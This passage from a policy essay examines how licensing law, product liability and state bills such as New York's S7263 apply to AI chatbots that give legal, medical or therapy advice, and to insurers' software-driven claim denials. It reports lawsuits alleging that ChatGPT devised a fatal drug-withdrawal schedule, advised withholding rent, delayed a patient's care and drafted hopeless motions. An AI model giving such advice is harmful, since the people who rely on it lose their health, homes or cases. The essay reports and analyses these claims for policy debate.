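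Users would also lose protections they may assume they have. The lawyer-client relationship makes a lawyer liable for malpractice, but users have no such relationship with a chatbot. Their conversations with it may not be confidential either. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* compares two federal decisions from 10 February 2026. In New York, a judge held that prosecutors could use documents a defendant had made with Claude, partly because Claude is not a licensed professional who owes him duties. In Michigan, another judge protected the ChatGPT materials of a woman representing herself, because she was in effect her own lawyer. A person who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot without the lawyer's knowledge could therefore be creating evidence the other side can use.

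Even if the defence succeeded, OpenAI could still be held liable on other grounds that don't depend on whether software can hold a licence. *Designed to Cross* argues that product liability fits the facts better. On that view, a court would ask whether OpenAI could foresee that people in legal disputes would rely on ChatGPT, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. A ruling on the design would apply to every user, whereas a ruling on what ChatGPT told Dela Torre would invite a lawsuit over every conversation.

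Users have begun to bring such cases themselves:

- In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, reports their claim that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine by designing a schedule for her to come off her anti-seizure drug.
- A Danish tenant, Klaus Elmfelt, says that ChatGPT assured him that he could withhold his rent without risking eviction, and drafted the letter to his landlord. He lost his home after three months of unpaid rent, according to Proto Thema's *ChatGPT*.
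- A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. They are closer to the purpose of licensing law than Nippon Life's claim is, because the people suing, or their family members, relied on the advice. Public authorities can also act without deciding what counts as professional practice. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

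In lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI similarly argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a violent patient (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If courts agree, companies could offer services that resemble a professional's without the duties the public expects to come with them.

### New York's bill and its retreat

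A New York bill would have closed this gap by treating the software's output as if a person had produced it. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it as Senate Bill 7263 in April 2025. The original text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), barred anyone who runs a chatbot from letting it give a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime or unauthorised practice if it came from a human. The ban covered law, medicine and more than a dozen other fields. Anyone harmed could sue for their losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful.

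A company couldn't escape liability just by telling users that they were talking to a machine. This was reasonable, because licensing protects clients who can't judge advice for themselves, and a notice doesn't make them better able to judge it. An unlicensed person who drafts someone else's court papers breaks the law even if they admit that they aren't a lawyer. But because the ban was so broad, a company that was honest about its product could make it lawful only by restricting its answers.

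The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI, which doesn't speak for the whole association, supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026). But the committee had "significant concerns" about applying one rule to fields as different as optometry and interior design. It would have preferred to start with the professions where mistakes most directly threaten people's health, safety or constitutional rights.

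Critics thought the ban was too vague to obey. In Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), Oliver Roberts, a law teacher who also runs an AI company, points out that the bill defined neither "substantive" nor "permit", so a company couldn't tell whether it was liable for every bad answer or only for those it had carelessly failed to prevent. The safest response would be to switch off anything close to legal help, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. Roberts also objects that the bill exempted developers who license their models to others, even though these developers control much of what a model does. The exemption was narrower than he suggests, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and would have been liable for it.

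The vagueness came partly from existing law, which has never defined legal advice precisely. A human adviser can usually stay well away from the blurred line, but a chatbot that answers millions of questions will constantly come close to it. According to *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026), the original bill would also have let private lawsuits, instead of state regulators, settle where the line falls.

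The sponsor's description of her bill was much narrower than its text. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) writes that people could still ask a chatbot for general information and advice as long as it did not present itself as a licensed professional. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, asked for wording that matched this description, and the Senate sponsors largely supplied it in May 2026.

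The New York State Senate's amended text bars operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is still no defence, which makes more sense here because a notice in small print doesn't undo a chatbot's claim to be a doctor. The operator isn't liable if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards. Harmed users can no longer sue under the bill, and only the attorney general can, for penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

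The amendment removed most of the vagueness, but also most of the protection. In the complaint, ChatGPT analyses a letter from Dela Torre's lawyer and drafts her motions, but never tells her that it is a lawyer. The original text would probably have covered this, but the amended text would not. A penalty of $15,000 a day also comes to about $5.5 million a year, which a large AI company could treat as a routine business expense.

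Even the narrower bill has stalled. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and has not had a floor vote since, while the Assembly's version reached the last stage before a vote. If neither chamber acts before the two-year session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul's other decisions suggest what she might sign. In November she vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI platform to warn users that its output may be inaccurate. According to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), she thought the bill could conflict with free-speech protections because it also covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. A month earlier she had signed a law limiting companion chatbots for children, which Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban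 on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* describes. That law covers a particular group of users and a dozen specific kinds of behaviour.

### False credentials and AI therapy

Other legislatures have mostly avoided defining professional advice for all professions. Virginia dropped a bill like New York's original bill in committee, according to the law firm Dechert. In March 2026, Vermont, New Jersey, Washington and Colorado had bills pending about AI that claims mental health credentials. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care.

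Such laws are easy to apply, because it is clear whether a chatbot claimed to be a nurse. They overlap with consumer law, which already prohibits false advertising. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its AI service worked like a human lawyer. But a ban on false credentials doesn't cover a chatbot that says it isn't a lawyer and then gives the same advice.

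Illinois went further with therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide it. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with safeguards, for tasks such as preparing notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapy with a client, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Dechert lists Nevada and Tennessee as other states with laws on AI in mental health care.

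A strict rule is reasonable for therapy, since a person in crisis may be unable to recognise bad advice or to leave the conversation. But the Illinois act doesn't cover self-help material that makes no claim to be therapy. It clearly covers a company that advertises an AI therapist, though it may not cover a general chatbot that a depressed man talks to every night about his marriage, even if he uses it as a therapist. The act will probably also affect people who can't get an appointment with a therapist more than people who already see one.

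### Denials signed in seconds

Many states already required a doctor to make any decision by a health insurer to refuse care, but the doctor's role could be nominal. In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that the insurer Cigna used software to compare each claim with a list of approved tests and conditions and flag the mismatches. Doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

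That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, the same denials would have taken 15,000 hours. Cigna answered that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and that patients had already had their treatment, so nobody was refused care. Patients could still be left with the bill, and the signature on the denial implied that a doctor had judged their case.

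Reports like this helped prompt California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. The act bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

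The act restricts refusals but leaves insurers free to let software approve care. This uses doctors' time well. If software approves 900 of 1,000 requests immediately, a doctor has only 100 left to examine. A patient who gets the care his own doctor ordered also has little reason to want a second opinion from his insurer. However, software may approve useless or harmful treatment without anyone at the insurer noticing.

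Requiring only a doctor's signature would not have changed what happened at Cigna, where licensed doctors signed every denial. California already reserved such denials to licensed professionals before the act. The act's more valuable requirement is the duty to consider the patient's own record, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But the act sets no minimum time, and a doctor who opens the file after software has marked it for denial is at risk of automation bias. Arizona has tried to address this by requiring insurers' medical directors, since mid-2026, to use independent medical judgement when they deny care and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

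There is little public evidence on whether insurers comply. California's regulators may inspect the software, but the act doesn't require insurers to publish how long their doctors spend on each denial or how often they overrule the software. Appeals offer a partial check. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that patients in private Medicare plans appealed fewer than 12% of refusals of advance approval in 2023, and that the plans reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals at least in part. Those plans follow federal rules, not California's, and patients probably appeal the least justified refusals. Still, the figures suggest that many wrong denials stand because nobody challenges them.

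A regulator could learn more by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials blind, as Utah could do with its renewals. If the reviewers would have approved 5% of the denials from insurers whose doctors took several minutes, and 20% from those whose doctors took seconds, there would be a strong case for a minimum review time. If the rates were the same, the regulator would do better to test the software.

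### Bad advice or no advice

Stricter rules on chatbots would spare some people bad advice but deprive others of the only help they have. Demand for that help is high. Escher and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of people bringing federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since ChatGPT's release. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of these litigants' filings.

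It is much less clear that the help works. Escher and colleagues also cite evidence that litigants who draft court documents with AI get worse results. The documents may be bad, or AI may let people bring weak cases they would otherwise have dropped. Dela Torre's motion was hopeless before ChatGPT drafted it. In a case like hers, using the chatbot also burdens the other side and the court, which a study of users alone would miss.

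The balance depends on what each user would have done otherwise. Suppose 1,000 tenants facing eviction use a chatbot, and 45% of them keep their homes. Of those who would have had no help, 40% would have kept their homes anyway. Of those who would have seen a lawyer, 70% would have. If 100 of the 1,000 would have seen a lawyer, the chatbot saves 45 homes among the other 900 and costs 25 among the 100, a gain of 20. If *s* is the share who would have seen a lawyer, the chatbot does more good than harm when:

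5 × (1 − *s*) > 25 × *s*

This holds as long as *s* is below one in six. Dela Torre is one of the people who lose, because she gave up a lawyer who had advised her correctly and used a chatbot instead. A rule that made chatbots refer users to free lawyers, or to lawyers they already have, could reduce those losses without taking anything from people who have no lawyer.

No one has measured these numbers well, and they would differ between eviction, immigration and medicine. A ban would make sense in a field where people who have no other help do worse with a chatbot than without one. A court's self-help centre could test this by randomly offering some visitors a chatbot and others its usual leaflets. If one state restricted legal chatbots and its neighbour didn't, researchers could also compare how eviction rates among tenants without lawyers changed in each.

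Liability is the better tool where chatbots help most people and those they harm can discover and prove it. Researchers would need to know how many harmed users make a claim. If bad advice costs each victim $1,000 and one in 100 recovers the money, the company pays $10 for every $1,000 of harm and has little reason to improve. Liability also works badly for harm that money can't repair, such as a deportation. In either case, a public authority would have to act before anyone was hurt.

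Certification requires tests that predict what happens to real users, but chatbots' exam scores are only weakly linked to the results people get with them. *Designed to Cross* proposes to certify legal software that keeps records for audit, warns users when it lacks information on the local rules, and refuses by design to give conclusions about a user's own case. The records and warnings would be useful, but the refusal would amount to a ban on personal advice, even for people whom a trial had shown to benefit from it. Lovén's workflow credential would allow more, since a regulator could certify a system for answering eviction notices if tenants did better with it than with no help.
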